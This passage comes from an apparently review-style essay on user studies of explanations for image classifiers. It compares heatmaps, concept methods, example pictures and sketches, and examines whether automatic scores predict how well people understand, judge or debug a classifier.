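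Students who used the graph got an average of 8.6 questions out of 10 right, compared with 5.4 for those who used I-GOS heatmaps and 5.3 for those who used Grad-CAM heatmaps. Guessing would give an average of 5. Students who used the graph were also less confident when they were wrong than when they were right, while those who used heatmaps were about equally confident in both cases.

These questions suit the graph well. In the goldfinch example, the classifier is 88% confident when given the head and wing, but 35% confident when given the wing and tail. If one copy shows roughly the head and wing and the other roughly the wing and tail, the graph nearly contains the answer. Students could also click on a copy to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. In tests with 40 more students, scores fell significantly when Shitole and colleagues removed either the clicking or everything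 below the graph's top row.

The study shows that people can read the graph and extend it to combinations it doesn't list. Heatmaps evidently don't support this, since they give each region a single score and don't score combinations. But every question about a photograph came with an explanation of that same photograph, so the study didn't test whether someone who has studied ten graphs can predict the label of an eleventh picture. Colin and colleagues asked that question about heatmaps.

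### Synthetic pictures against real photographs

Feature visualisation needs a different kind of test because a synthetic picture explains part of the network rather than a prediction. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict which of two photographs strongly activated an individual feature map in an InceptionV1 network. In one condition, participants could look at nine synthetic pictures made to activate the feature map as much as possible and nine made to activate it as little as possible. In another, they had real photographs with very high and very low activations instead. None of these reference pictures was made from the two photographs in the question, so they could stay on the screen without giving the answer away.

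The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic pictures, 92% with real photographs, and close to 50% with neither. They also answered almost four seconds faster with the photographs. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with synthetic pictures and 91% with photographs. With just one strongly activating picture as a guide, they were right 64% and 73% of the time, respectively. Neither experience with neural networks nor choosing feature maps known for their attractive visualisations made a significant difference.

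Synthetic pictures clearly help, but example photographs help people more in predicting how a feature map responds to photographs, and they take far less effort to produce. Testing people on photographs may have given the example photographs an unfair advantage, but Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to understand how a network behaves on natural images. They also deliberately made the test easy by taking the two photographs in each question from opposite ends of the activation range. Participants did not predict class labels, and knowing what activates one feature map is several steps away from knowing when a network will classify an image as a husky.

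### Do concepts supply what maps lack?

If heatmaps fail because they show where the important parts of an image are but not what they represent, concept-based explanations should do better. Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT and ACE, the method that clusters image segments, on Colin's three tasks. One group saw CRAFT's full output, which combines the class's concepts with a heatmap of each concept in the picture. Another saw only the concepts, which explain the class but not the individual picture. Each group had 22 to 32 people.

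A later experiment, in *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), tested CRAFT and ACE again. The paper describes a method that ranks the features in a network's last layer by their contribution to the predicted class and keeps just enough of them to reproduce the label. In a ResNet-50, one feature is typically enough. The method then looks for a region of the picture that switches the feature off when blurred, and draws a box around that region. Geng and colleagues recruited 531 people and analysed the answers of 465, in groups of 18 to 45. They replaced the leaf images, which were no longer available, with images of otters and beavers.

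| Utility | ACE | CRAFT, concepts only | CRAFT | VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fel and colleagues* | | | | |
| Huskies and wolves | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.53 | – |
| Leaves | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 | – |
| Foxes | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 | – |
| *Geng and colleagues* | | | | |
| Huskies and wolves | 1.01 | – | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| Otters and beavers | 0.96 | – | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Foxes | 0.93 | – | 0.92 | 0.98 |

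CRAFT's Utility of 1.53 is the highest in either study and means that people predicted the biased classifier correctly 94% of the time. Yet in the later study, people who used CRAFT were right only 61% of the time about huskies and wolves, worse than people without explanations. Lack of practice can't be the reason, because Geng and colleagues trained people on more pictures (30 instead of 15).

The two studies may have reached different results because they displayed the explanations differently. Geng and colleagues showed all three methods as boxes on the picture to keep the comparison even. This suits VisionLogic, which already works with boxes. CRAFT normally shows a set of image crops for each concept, which let people see what the concept is, while a box shows only where it is. If the boxes replaced the crops, the experiment removed the feature that was supposed to make concepts better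 than maps. The studies also used different photographs. In both, the most successful method was tested by its own inventors, which is common in this field but is a good reason for independent researchers to repeat the comparison.

VisionLogic's advantage over no explanation was significant for the huskies (p = 0.03) but not for the otters and beavers (p = 0.16), although it beat ACE and CRAFT significantly in both tasks. People without explanations already got 89% of the otters and beavers right, so the highest possible Utility was 1.12, which left little room for a bigger benefit. In the fox task, people without explanations were right 86% of the time, compared with 60% in Colin's version, so the two fox results come from tasks of different difficulty. Even so, no concept method has helped with the foxes in either version.

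Fel and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT's concepts make sense to people. Participants saw five image crops and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. When the crops came from ordinary concepts, 36 machine-learning practitioners were right 70% of the time and 37 laypeople 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. With the finer concepts that CRAFT gets by factorising again at an earlier layer, practitioners scored 75% and laypeople 67%, though only the laypeople's improvement was significant. These results show people can usually see what the crops have in common. But the test doesn't involve the classifier's predictions, so people could recognise the concepts and still be no better at predicting the classifier on the foxes.

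### Just looking at inputs and outputs

Researchers should design the no-explanation condition as carefully as the explanations. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) gave people without explanations a well-designed display of 50 pictures, sorted into five columns by the network's score. They compared this display with counterfactual images and automatically extracted concepts. They analysed 192 of the 240 participants, with 71 in the group that saw only the sorted pictures, 62 in the counterfactual group and 59 in the concept group.

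The pictures showed two kinds of invented animal made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. Sixt and colleagues had made colour a clue to the class when the legs were ambiguous, and linked the shape of the blocks to the legs. After studying the display, people said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network, so guessing would be right half the time. This tests whether people had learned what the network relies on, but it isn't forward simulation, because nobody predicted a label.

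| Correct answers | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| Overall | 81% | 85% | 32% |

Counterfactuals were no better overall than the sorted pictures (p = 0.44). They made the legs and the colour bias easier to find, because each row of images showed one animal changing gradually from Peeky to Stretchy. But they also changed the background very slightly, which some people took as a sign that the background mattered.

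The group shown concepts did worse than guessing. Most of them thought the background was relevant, and many were confused because the highlighted region covered the whole animal. Colour, block shape and legs all occupy the same place, so concept explanations that only highlight regions can't separate them.

But this doesn't show that concepts are worse than nothing. The network's activations could be negative, so Sixt and colleagues couldn't use the non-negative factorisation that gives CRAFT its readable parts. The five concepts they displayed were only weakly correlated with the network's score (0.21 to 0.34). Unlike the other two displays, the concept display didn't sort the examples by the network's output. The concept group therefore lacked information that the comparison group had, whereas people in Colin's experiments saw the explanations in addition to the labels.

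### Class-level explanations against maps

To find out whether a class-level explanation prepares people better than a set of heatmaps, a study would need both, plus a no-explanation group, all tested at the same time on the same pictures. None of the experiments above has this design:

| Study | Heatmaps | Class-level explanation | No-explanation condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues | yes | no | yes |
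| Alqaraawi and colleagues | yes | no | yes |
| Shen and Huang | yes | no | yes |
| Shitole and colleagues | yes | no | same people, before the explanation |
| Sixt and colleagues | no | yes | yes |
| Fel and colleagues | from Colin's study | yes | from Colin's study |
| Geng and colleagues | only as a control | concepts, shown as boxes | yes |

The control in the last row is also unclear. Geng and colleagues describe it as a map of what catches the eye, but they cite the 2013 paper that introduced the plain gradient, which does depend on the classifier.

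Fel and colleagues come closest. Their figures for heatmaps and for no explanation are identical to Colin's, so they evidently compared their new participants with the earlier ones. Colin and colleagues designed the experiment to allow this, and it saves money, but people recruited at different times may differ in ways unrelated to the explanations.

People predicted the classifier about as well with CRAFT's concepts alone as with heatmaps. In the husky task, those who saw only the concepts were right 84.8% of the time, against 82.5% for Grad-CAM, a difference of about half a question out of 21. For the leaves, the concepts were level with the best heatmaps, and neither kind of explanation helped with the foxes. In Geng's husky task, individual scores typically varied by about 18 percentage points around the group's average. If Fel's participants varied as much, the difference between two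 such groups is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance. CRAFT's full output was 12 points ahead of Grad-CAM for the huskies, which is harder to attribute to chance. But it combined a class-level explanation with heatmaps of each picture, so the result supports using both rather than replacing heatmaps.

The husky task is also unlikely to reveal a difference between heatmaps and class-level explanations. The classifier relies on the background in practically every picture, so 15 heatmaps all show the same rule and together amount to a class-level explanation. A difference should appear when a classifier has several rules. If it recognised half the wolves by snow and the rest by a fence, a forest or a collar, someone with 15 heatmaps might never see a collar, while a good class-level explanation would list it.

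Such an experiment would not be expensive. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one method on one task costs about $50. If scores varied as much as they did in that study, reliably detecting a five-point difference would take about 200 people per group, or less than $300 per group at the rate they paid.

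## Do explanations help people judge answers and find faults?

A doctor or a birdwatcher has the classifier's label and must decide whether to accept it, while a developer wants to find the classifier's faults before anyone relies on it. Few people need to predict the label. Experiments on judging labels or finding faults can show participants the explanation while they answer, because they don't have to predict a hidden label that it might reveal.

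### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 laypeople to accept or reject labels from a ResNet-34. Half of them judged ordinary ImageNet pictures and half judged pictures of 120 dog breeds. Before each question, they read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three typical pictures of it. They then saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. One group saw nothing else. Other groups also saw one of the following:

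- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for a mask of fixed area
- a map of the most eye-catching object, from a program that ignores the classifier
- the three most similar training pictures with the predicted label.

A third of the pictures had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third contained small adversarial changes that made the classifier fail. On ImageNet, people were right 76.1% of the time with the similar pictures, between 72.1% and 73.9% with the maps, and 72.4% with the confidence alone. They did significantly better with the similar pictures than with Grad-CAM or the eye-catching map. On dogs, people were right 61.7% of the time with the confidence alone, and significantly less often with the similar pictures (57.2%) or extremal perturbation (56.7%).

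The unaltered pictures show what went wrong. Useful help would make people accept more correct labels without accepting more wrong ones:

| Shown with the label | ImageNet, correct labels accepted | ImageNet, wrong labels accepted | Dogs, correct labels accepted | Dogs, wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 86% | 39% | 75% | 58% |
| Grad-CAM | 89% | 41% | 78% | 61% |
| Extremal perturbation | 87% | 40% | 79% | 68% |
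| Eye-catching object | 84% | 40% | 71% | 54% |
| Similar pictures | 89% | 37% | 80% | 67% |

When people saw similar pictures, the gap between correct and wrong labels grew from 46 to 53 points on ImageNet but shrank from 17 to 13 on dogs. If the classifier mistakes a bee-eater for a lorikeet, three pictures of lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacks. If it mistakes one breed of dog for another, the three dogs look much like the one in the photograph, which a layperson takes as confirmation. Nguyen and colleagues note that heatmaps often just highlight the main object, whether or not the label is correct.

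They also compared people with an automatic rule that accepts every AI label above a set confidence. Half of the labels on the unaltered test pictures were wrong, far more than usual, so they reweighted the results to match the usual error rate. On ImageNet, the rule scored 80.8%, people shown only the confidence scored 84.8%, and people shown heatmaps scored up to 88.8%. On dogs, the rule scored 81.1%. People shown the confidence alone or heatmaps did worse, scoring as low as 76.5%, while those shown similar pictures reached 82.9%.

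This comparison favors the people, because their estimates leave out pictures with a confidence of 0.3 to 0.4 or 0.6 to 0.8, while the rule's score includes them. On the remaining ImageNet pictures, the rule is right for all the easy ones (75.2%) and wrong for all the hard ones (7.6%), because of how the researchers defined the two groups. If it is right for half of the rest, it scores about 84%, and the same calculation for dogs also gives about 84%. By this estimate, people shown only the confidence match the rule on ImageNet, and even those shown similar pictures do slightly worse than the rule on dogs.

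The heatmaps still have an advantage on ImageNet after this correction, but little of it comes from catching mistakes. Most pictures in the ordinary mix are ones that the classifier labels correctly and confidently. People accepted 98% of those labels with Grad-CAM and 92% without a map. Even with the map that didn't depend on the classifier, people scored about six points above the rule's published score, so part of the benefit may simply be reassurance.

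Eleven machine-learning researchers also did the ImageNet task. The six who saw similar pictures were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time. This agrees with the result for lay participants, but the groups were tiny and this part of the study had no group without explanations.

### Believing explanations of wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each to compare Grad-CAM with three classifiers that have built-in explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions. ProtoPNet compares parts of the photograph with prototypes, which are patches of training pictures, and ProtoTree applies a series of yes-or-no tests based on prototypes. In the first task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the class names, so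 people had to rely on the explanation.

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, people believed 60% of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust. The experiment can't quite show that, because it had no group without explanations, and people may believe just as many wrong predictions without them. The small gap between the columns supports a more solid finding, that people could barely tell the explanation of a wrong prediction from that of a correct one.

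In the second task, people saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM on birds, they picked correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. When asked instead which class the classifier had chosen, they answered correctly for 53.6% of the images it misclassified. So the maps helped people somewhat in identifying the classifier's choice, but hardly at all in seeing when it was wrong.

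People still wanted explanations. They would switch to a classifier without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones such as self-driving cars. Given the results above, explanations would not be worth that loss of accuracy.

The prototype results need more caution because *HIVE* simplified the explanations. Its ProtoTree has 511 decision points, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Participants in the main studies therefore saw the model's earlier decisions for a picture and made only the last two themselves. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the framework also sorts prototypes by class and hides how strongly each one responded, unlike how many of these classifiers reach a decision. *HIVE* may underrate the full explanations, though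 people wouldn't benefit from explanations too complicated to follow.

### Marking the parts that match

Viewers who are shown similar pictures still have to work out what makes them similar. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) built two classifiers that show which parts match. Each finds the 50 training pictures most like the photograph as a whole, then ranks them again by their five best-matching pairs of patches. The most common label among the top 20 becomes the prediction. The viewer sees up to five of these training pictures with the matching patches marked.

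In one example, a classifier that compares whole images labelled an ibex "parachute", because the photograph and the parachute pictures all showed clouds in a blue sky. Matching patches on the animal gave the right label. These explanations are also part of the decision, whereas the 2021 study chose its similar pictures after the classifier had decided. On ImageNet, the two classifiers were slightly less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, at 74.9% and 74.4% compared with 76.1%.

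About 700 laypeople accepted or rejected labels for ImageNet or bird pictures, with around 60 people for each method and dataset. Marked patches were more useful than plain similar pictures, and helped people reject wrong labels more accurately than any other method tested. However, the plain pictures came from a different classifier, so some of the difference could be because one classifier's mistakes were easier to spot.

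Nguyen and colleagues also report that people and AI together did better than either alone when the AI handled the pictures it was confident about and people handled the rest. This can work without explanations if people do better than the AI on the pictures they are given, so the result supports dividing the work this way but doesn't measure how much the marked patches contributed.

### Concepts that people can change

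A concept bottleneck model classifies an image using concepts that people have defined, such as "plaque" or "scale" for a skin condition. If a concept looks wrong, the user can correct it with a slider and see whether the label changes. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues tested whether these corrections help (*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, 2025).

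Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten pictures of skin as melanoma or a harmless growth. The model was right about seven of the ten. The participants were right 78.3% of the time, but the study had no comparison group without the model or without concepts. The half who also saw heatmaps scored 81.7%, against 75.0% for the other half (p = 0.09). Participants who used the sliders scored 78.6%, and those who didn't scored 78.0%.

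Furby and colleagues conclude that doctors over-trusted the model when they didn't use the sliders, because they agreed with 82% of its diagnoses although it was only 70% accurate. When they did use the sliders, they agreed with 66% of its original diagnoses. But the doctors chose when to use the sliders, and they probably did so more often when a diagnosis already looked doubtful, so the sliders may have had no effect on trust. The model may also have been more than 70% accurate in the cases where doctors didn't use them.

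In the larger study, 104 laypeople played blackjack with advice from a model that read the cards from a picture. The model's concepts included the dealer's first card and the total of the player's hand. One version of the model recommended the best move for 98.9% of its test pictures and the other for 81.3%.

| Model | Suggested move only | Move and concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 84.6% | 91.0% |
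| Inaccurate | 78.1% | 81.4% |

The figures are the share of best moves that people made. Concepts improved play in a one-tailed test (p = 0.042), which looks for an effect in one direction only, but a two-tailed test would give about 0.08. Adding the sliders produced no significant gain (p = 0.27).

People who used the sliders agreed with the model 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% for those who didn't. Furby and colleagues see a risk of over-trust, since accuracy didn't clearly rise with agreement. But people more often trusted the accurate model too little than too much. Following all its suggestions would have produced the best move almost every time, and no group came close to that rate.

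When people adjusted the concepts, they usually made them more accurate, but the model's label mostly didn't improve. In the skin study, only 14 of the 93 interventions changed the diagnosis. A doctor can correctly mark a lesion as having scales, but the diagnosis may stay the same because the model gives scales hardly any weight.

### Sketches

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) replaces the heatmap with a line drawing. It finds the concepts behind a prediction, such as a raised eyebrow, locates each one with Grad-CAM and draws the photograph in a few strokes that emphasise those places. The drawing is meant to show what the evidence looks like as well as where it is.

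In the main test, 176 people saw a face, or an explanation of one, for a fraction of a second and named the expression. At 33 milliseconds, they identified the classifier's label better from sketches than from the photograph, and worst from heatmaps shown without the photograph. With more time, they did best with the photograph. In interviews, ten laypeople looked at images of skin lesions with the sketches drawn over them. They said the strokes drew their attention to uneven borders and asymmetry, though some said the lines took time to understand.

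None of this tests whether people can spot the classifier's mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. This needs checking because, for faces, the program adjusts the strokes to fit the predicted label as well as to resemble the photograph. If the classifier mistakes a sad face for an angry one, the sketch may look angrier than the face. That would still count as a success in the speed test, which measured agreement with the classifier's label.

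### Finding a shortcut nobody has mentioned

Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on snow knows what to look for in an explanation, but developers usually don't have a specific clue in mind. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on pictures with planted clues and verified that the networks relied on those clues. They then tested heatmaps, concept activation vectors and rankings of influential training pictures, assuming that the user doesn't know what the clue is.

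All three kinds of explanation were ineffective in this situation, especially for clues that were hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps could also make it look as if a network relied on a clue when it didn't, much as the watermarks in Clark's experiments looked bright whatever the network had learned. A developer can therefore miss a real shortcut or waste time trying to fix one that the network doesn't use.

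*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, covers this study and an earlier one from the same group. Participants decided how strongly to recommend a classifier for sale. With heatmaps, they were less likely to recommend a biased classifier and more likely to recommend a sound one, but they didn't fully reject the biased one. Müller counts this as a benefit, whereas Adebayo and colleagues treat it as evidence of limited value. Both views are reasonable, because the maps improved people's recommendations but not enough to keep a faulty product off the market. The maps helped with shortcuts but not with other faults, such as wrongly labelled training data. For those, people tended to ignore the maps and judge by the labels.

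*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation. Such a score can show that an explanation contains a trace of the shortcut, but a person still has to notice the trace and recognise what it means.

### Practitioners looking for bugs

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues watched 18 machine-learning practitioners each spend an hour examining a faulty classifier. The classifier recognised ten species of bird, and the researchers had chosen its training pictures to create specific faults. Every gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus, for example, and every pine grosbeak was a red male, although the females are yellow.

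The practitioners had SmoothGrad maps, class-level explanations in words and a table of the classifier's errors. To make the class-level explanations, online workers had named what the heatmaps highlighted, and software had counted how often each feature appeared in each class. For instance, the software could show how many of the pictures labelled "gila woodpecker" had a highlighted cactus.

Two thirds of the practitioners succeeded in finding bugs. They identified 3.5 on average, along with ways to fix them, and the best found seven. The average leaves out three experienced practitioners who found fewer than two and didn't want to look for bugs in this way. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so we don't know how many bugs people would have found from the photographs and the table of errors alone.

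The two kinds of explanation gave people different information. People learned from the class-level lists that red was the main evidence for "pine grosbeak". A heatmap then showed that one American goldfinch had received that label because the lighting had made part of the picture reddish. The lists didn't include brightness, and the single heatmap couldn't show that red mattered for the whole class.

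Most people started from the classifier's errors and rarely thought to check correct predictions. This is a serious gap, because a classifier that recognises woodpeckers by the cacti in the picture will do well on any test set where the two appear together. Explanations are most needed for such faults, since accuracy figures don't reveal them. Some practitioners found these faults by accident while investigating an error, and others by browsing the class-level lists, where "water" looked odd as evidence for a bird. Most considered this kind of fault only after the researchers prompted them.

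Balayn and colleagues also saw people draw wrong conclusions. Some assumed that the features a heatmap highlighted were sensible if the prediction was correct and not sensible if it was wrong. One participant decided after a few pictures that the classifier relied too much on colour, found more pictures that seemed to confirm this and stopped looking for other bugs.

### The pattern across 68 studies

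Müller's review covers 68 studies of heatmaps published up to early 2024 and excludes explanations that consist only of concepts or example pictures. Of these studies, 47 compared showing people heatmaps with showing them no explanation. Based on the published percentages, 26 of the 47 found a benefit in at least one case, 33 found no effect in at least one case, and 14 found a negative effect. The numbers add up to more than 47 because one study can report all three results for different tasks or types of picture.

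These counts don't show how large the effects were, and Müller warns against reading too much into them. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of how people performed. Comparing kinds of task is more informative.

| Task | Usual effect of heatmaps |
|---|---|
| *About the AI* | |
| Find a bias or bug | helpful, with some risk of misreading |
| Learn how the AI tells similar classes apart | helpful in the few studies available |
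| Understand why the AI confuses two classes | not helpful |
| *About the image* | |
| Label everyday objects | no convincing benefit |
| Label difficult or specialist images | rarely helpful, sometimes harmful |
| Learn to recognise new categories | helpful |

The specialist images included medical scans and sonar pictures of mines, and experts judged them. In one of the medical studies, heatmaps led doctors to see disease in healthy patients.

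Heatmaps mostly helped in tasks about the AI when its prediction was wrong, but they helped in tasks about the image only when the prediction was correct.

Müller's conclusion that the choice of heatmap method had surprisingly little impact looks too strong. Of the 38 studies in the review that used more than one version of a heatmap, 18 found differences, 9 found none, and the others didn't compare them. In Colin's husky task, too, Grad-CAM was far more useful than the plain gradient. It is safer to say that no method is reliably best, and that a better method won't help with a task for which heatmaps are unsuitable.

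### Why would it depend on who is right?

Müller explains the pattern by the heatmap's purpose in each kind of task. In a task about the AI, the heatmap should alert people when the AI does something wrong. In a task about the image, it should direct them to the right evidence, which it can do only if the AI has found that evidence.

The second half of this explanation fits the studies where people learned new categories. Wang and Vasconcelos, for example, used heatmaps to teach people to tell similar classes apart, and those people later did better on a test. Agreeing with the AI can't account for this improvement, so people must have learned something about the images.

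It fits less well when people accept or reject a label. If an explanation simply makes everyone say "yes" more often, accuracy rises for correct labels and falls for wrong ones, which looks like a benefit that appears only when the AI is right. This is close to what happened with the dogs. Extremal perturbation made people accept 4 percentage points more of the correct labels and 9 points more of the wrong ones. The map that ignored the classifier lowered acceptance of both by 4 points, and neither map directed people to better evidence.

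A similar doubt applies to tasks about the AI. People tend to expect a classifier to be right about pictures that they find easy themselves. A strange-looking heatmap can correct that expectation, which is how some researchers cited by Müller explain the benefit for wrong predictions. But a heatmap that made people more suspicious of every prediction would also help them judge the wrong ones, while making them worse at judging the correct ones. Some studies in the review did find that heatmaps were harmful when the AI was right. To distinguish insight from general suspicion, researchers need to report results for both correct and wrong predictions and check whether the gain on the wrong ones exceeds the loss on the correct ones.

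Explanations don't always help when the classifier is wrong, either. Heatmaps didn't help people predict when a classifier would confuse two species of fox, and in Shen and Huang's study they made people worse at guessing which wrong label the classifier had given. Müller suggests that the heatmaps for right and wrong predictions looked almost the same in these cases. The *HIVE* results support this, since people could hardly tell right predictions from wrong ones.

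Müller takes another proposal from a 2023 review by Fok and Weld, that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer. This explains several results that the distinction between image and AI does not. Almost anyone can check the label "lorikeet" against three pictures of lorikeets, but three pictures of a dog breed are little help to someone who can't tell it from similar breeds. A blackjack player can check from the cards whether the model has added them up correctly.

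The medical studies show that expertise alone isn't enough to judge a classifier's answers. A radiologist could check the statement "there is fluid at the base of the left lung", but a bright patch over the lung doesn't show what the classifier detected there.

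## Can automatic scores or ratings replace tests with people?

A developer with twenty versions of a heatmap method can't easily recruit a new group of people to test each one. Automatic scores such as deletion take almost no effort by comparison, and asking people which explanations they like is quicker than testing what they learned from them. But scores and ratings help in choosing a method only if they rank the methods in roughly the same order as tests of human performance do.

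### Ratings, performance and scores in one experiment

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared all three kinds of measure. They report results for 166 graduates with a background in information technology. Each participant saw heatmaps from only one method (Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME). For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three pictures with their heatmaps and estimated what percentage of the class a ResNet-50 labels correctly. They then judged which of six further pictures the model had labelled correctly.

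| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong answers about the six pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Automatic scores on which the method was best | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

People estimated the network's accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with either of the other methods. On the six pictures, only the difference between Grad-CAM and LIME was significant. Yet ratings of trust and satisfaction were practically the same in all three groups. Judging by the confidence intervals, a true difference in satisfaction of more than about a third of a point is unlikely. After two practice rounds, 96% of people agreed that they understood how to judge a classifier from such maps.

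Guided Backpropagation had the best automatic scores overall, and before collecting any data, Kares and colleagues had predicted that people would also do best with it. Yet it had failed the test in which Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights.

Grad-CAM's advantage may come partly from the display. Its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while the photograph was faint behind the LIME maps and missing behind the Guided Backpropagation maps, although participants could see the originals just above. The study also had no group without maps, so its results can rank the three methods but can't show that any of them helped. A ResNet-50 labels about 76% of ImageNet pictures correctly, so if the six pictures were typical, someone who answered "correct" every time would have been wrong about 24% of the time, less often than any of the groups.

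### Do better scores go with better performance?

Kares and colleagues also checked within each group whether people's estimates were more accurate for classes whose maps had good scores. Three of the seven scores are new here. Monotonicity measures whether the class probability rises in step with the map's values as pixels return to the picture. Entropy measures how spread out the map is. The energy pointing game measures the share of the map's total brightness inside a box people have drawn around the object.

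Out of 21 combinations of score and method, 12 had a significant association with people's errors. Only five of these were in the expected direction, with better scores going with smaller errors:

| Score | Methods, best score first | Expected direction | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Grad-CAM, LIME, Guided Backpropagation | – | LIME |
| Deletion | Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME | Guided Backpropagation, LIME | – |
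| Monotonicity | Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME | – | Guided Backpropagation |
| Sparseness | Grad-CAM, LIME, Guided Backpropagation | – | Guided Backpropagation, LIME |
| Entropy | Guided Backpropagation, LIME, Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
| Average sensitivity | LIME, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation | – | Grad-CAM, LIME |
| Energy pointing game | Guided Backpropagation, LIME, Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation | – |

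No score ranks the methods in the same order as people's estimates did, which was Grad-CAM first, then Guided Backpropagation, then LIME. This includes the energy pointing game, which measures the share of the map inside the box and is one of the two scores with associations only in the expected direction. Within the Grad-CAM group, people's error was 1.4 points smaller for each extra 0.1 of the map inside the box. The average share was 0.44 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.39 for Grad-CAM, so by that slope people should have done 0.7 points better with Guided Backpropagation, but they did 2.2 points worse. A score can therefore be related to people's performance across the maps of one method and still be misleading for choosing between methods.

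The sparseness results may have the wrong sign. Kares and colleagues treat low sparseness and low entropy as signs of a concentrated map, but the two scores rank the methods in exactly opposite orders. The Gini index, a common formula for sparseness, is higher for more concentrated maps. If they used it, Guided Backpropagation was best on five scores rather than four, and seven of the 12 associations were in the expected direction.

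The significance tests also overstate the evidence. About 55 people in each group judged 12 classes, which gave about 660 estimates per group but only 12 values of each score. The analysis allowed for differences between people but not between classes. If one class is unusually hard to judge, most of the group will misjudge it, and any score that happens to be unusual for that class will look related to their errors.

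Colin and colleagues, who had people predict a classifier's labels, compared methods rather than classes. They plotted each method's usefulness against its deletion score and found a weak relationship that may have been negative. In the husky and leaf tasks, the least useful methods included some that usually do best on deletion. They also tested whether simpler maps, meaning those that compress better as JPEG files, were more useful. They clearly were in the husky task, but the leaf results were inconclusive. Each task had only six methods, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.81 to be significant, and they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

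*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested three scores that compare a heatmap with a box around the object. All three correlated poorly with how accurately people working with the classifier judged whether its labels were right. The scores were unlikely to predict this accuracy well, because the researchers calculated them only for correctly labelled pictures, whereas people also had to reject wrong labels. A heatmap that neatly covers a dog also gets a good score, but it doesn't help someone decide whether the dog is a husky or a malamute.

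### When only correctness changes

None of these comparisons can show whether people need faithful explanations, because heatmap methods differ in many ways at once. A Grad-CAM map is smoother and simpler than a gradient map, and the two may also differ in faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore changed only the correctness of a heatmap, but they used time series rather than images.

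Baer and colleagues showed 200 participants jagged curves overlaid with heatmaps and asked them to predict whether an AI would call each curve A or B. The answer depended on a short stretch of the curve, which contained an added peak for A or an added valley for B. Random peaks and valleys of similar size hid this stretch, so people needed the heatmap to find it, but they still had to look at the shape underneath to get the answer. The researchers wrote the rule themselves instead of using a real classifier, so they knew the right explanation and could shift the highlighted area away from it by an exact amount.

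| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

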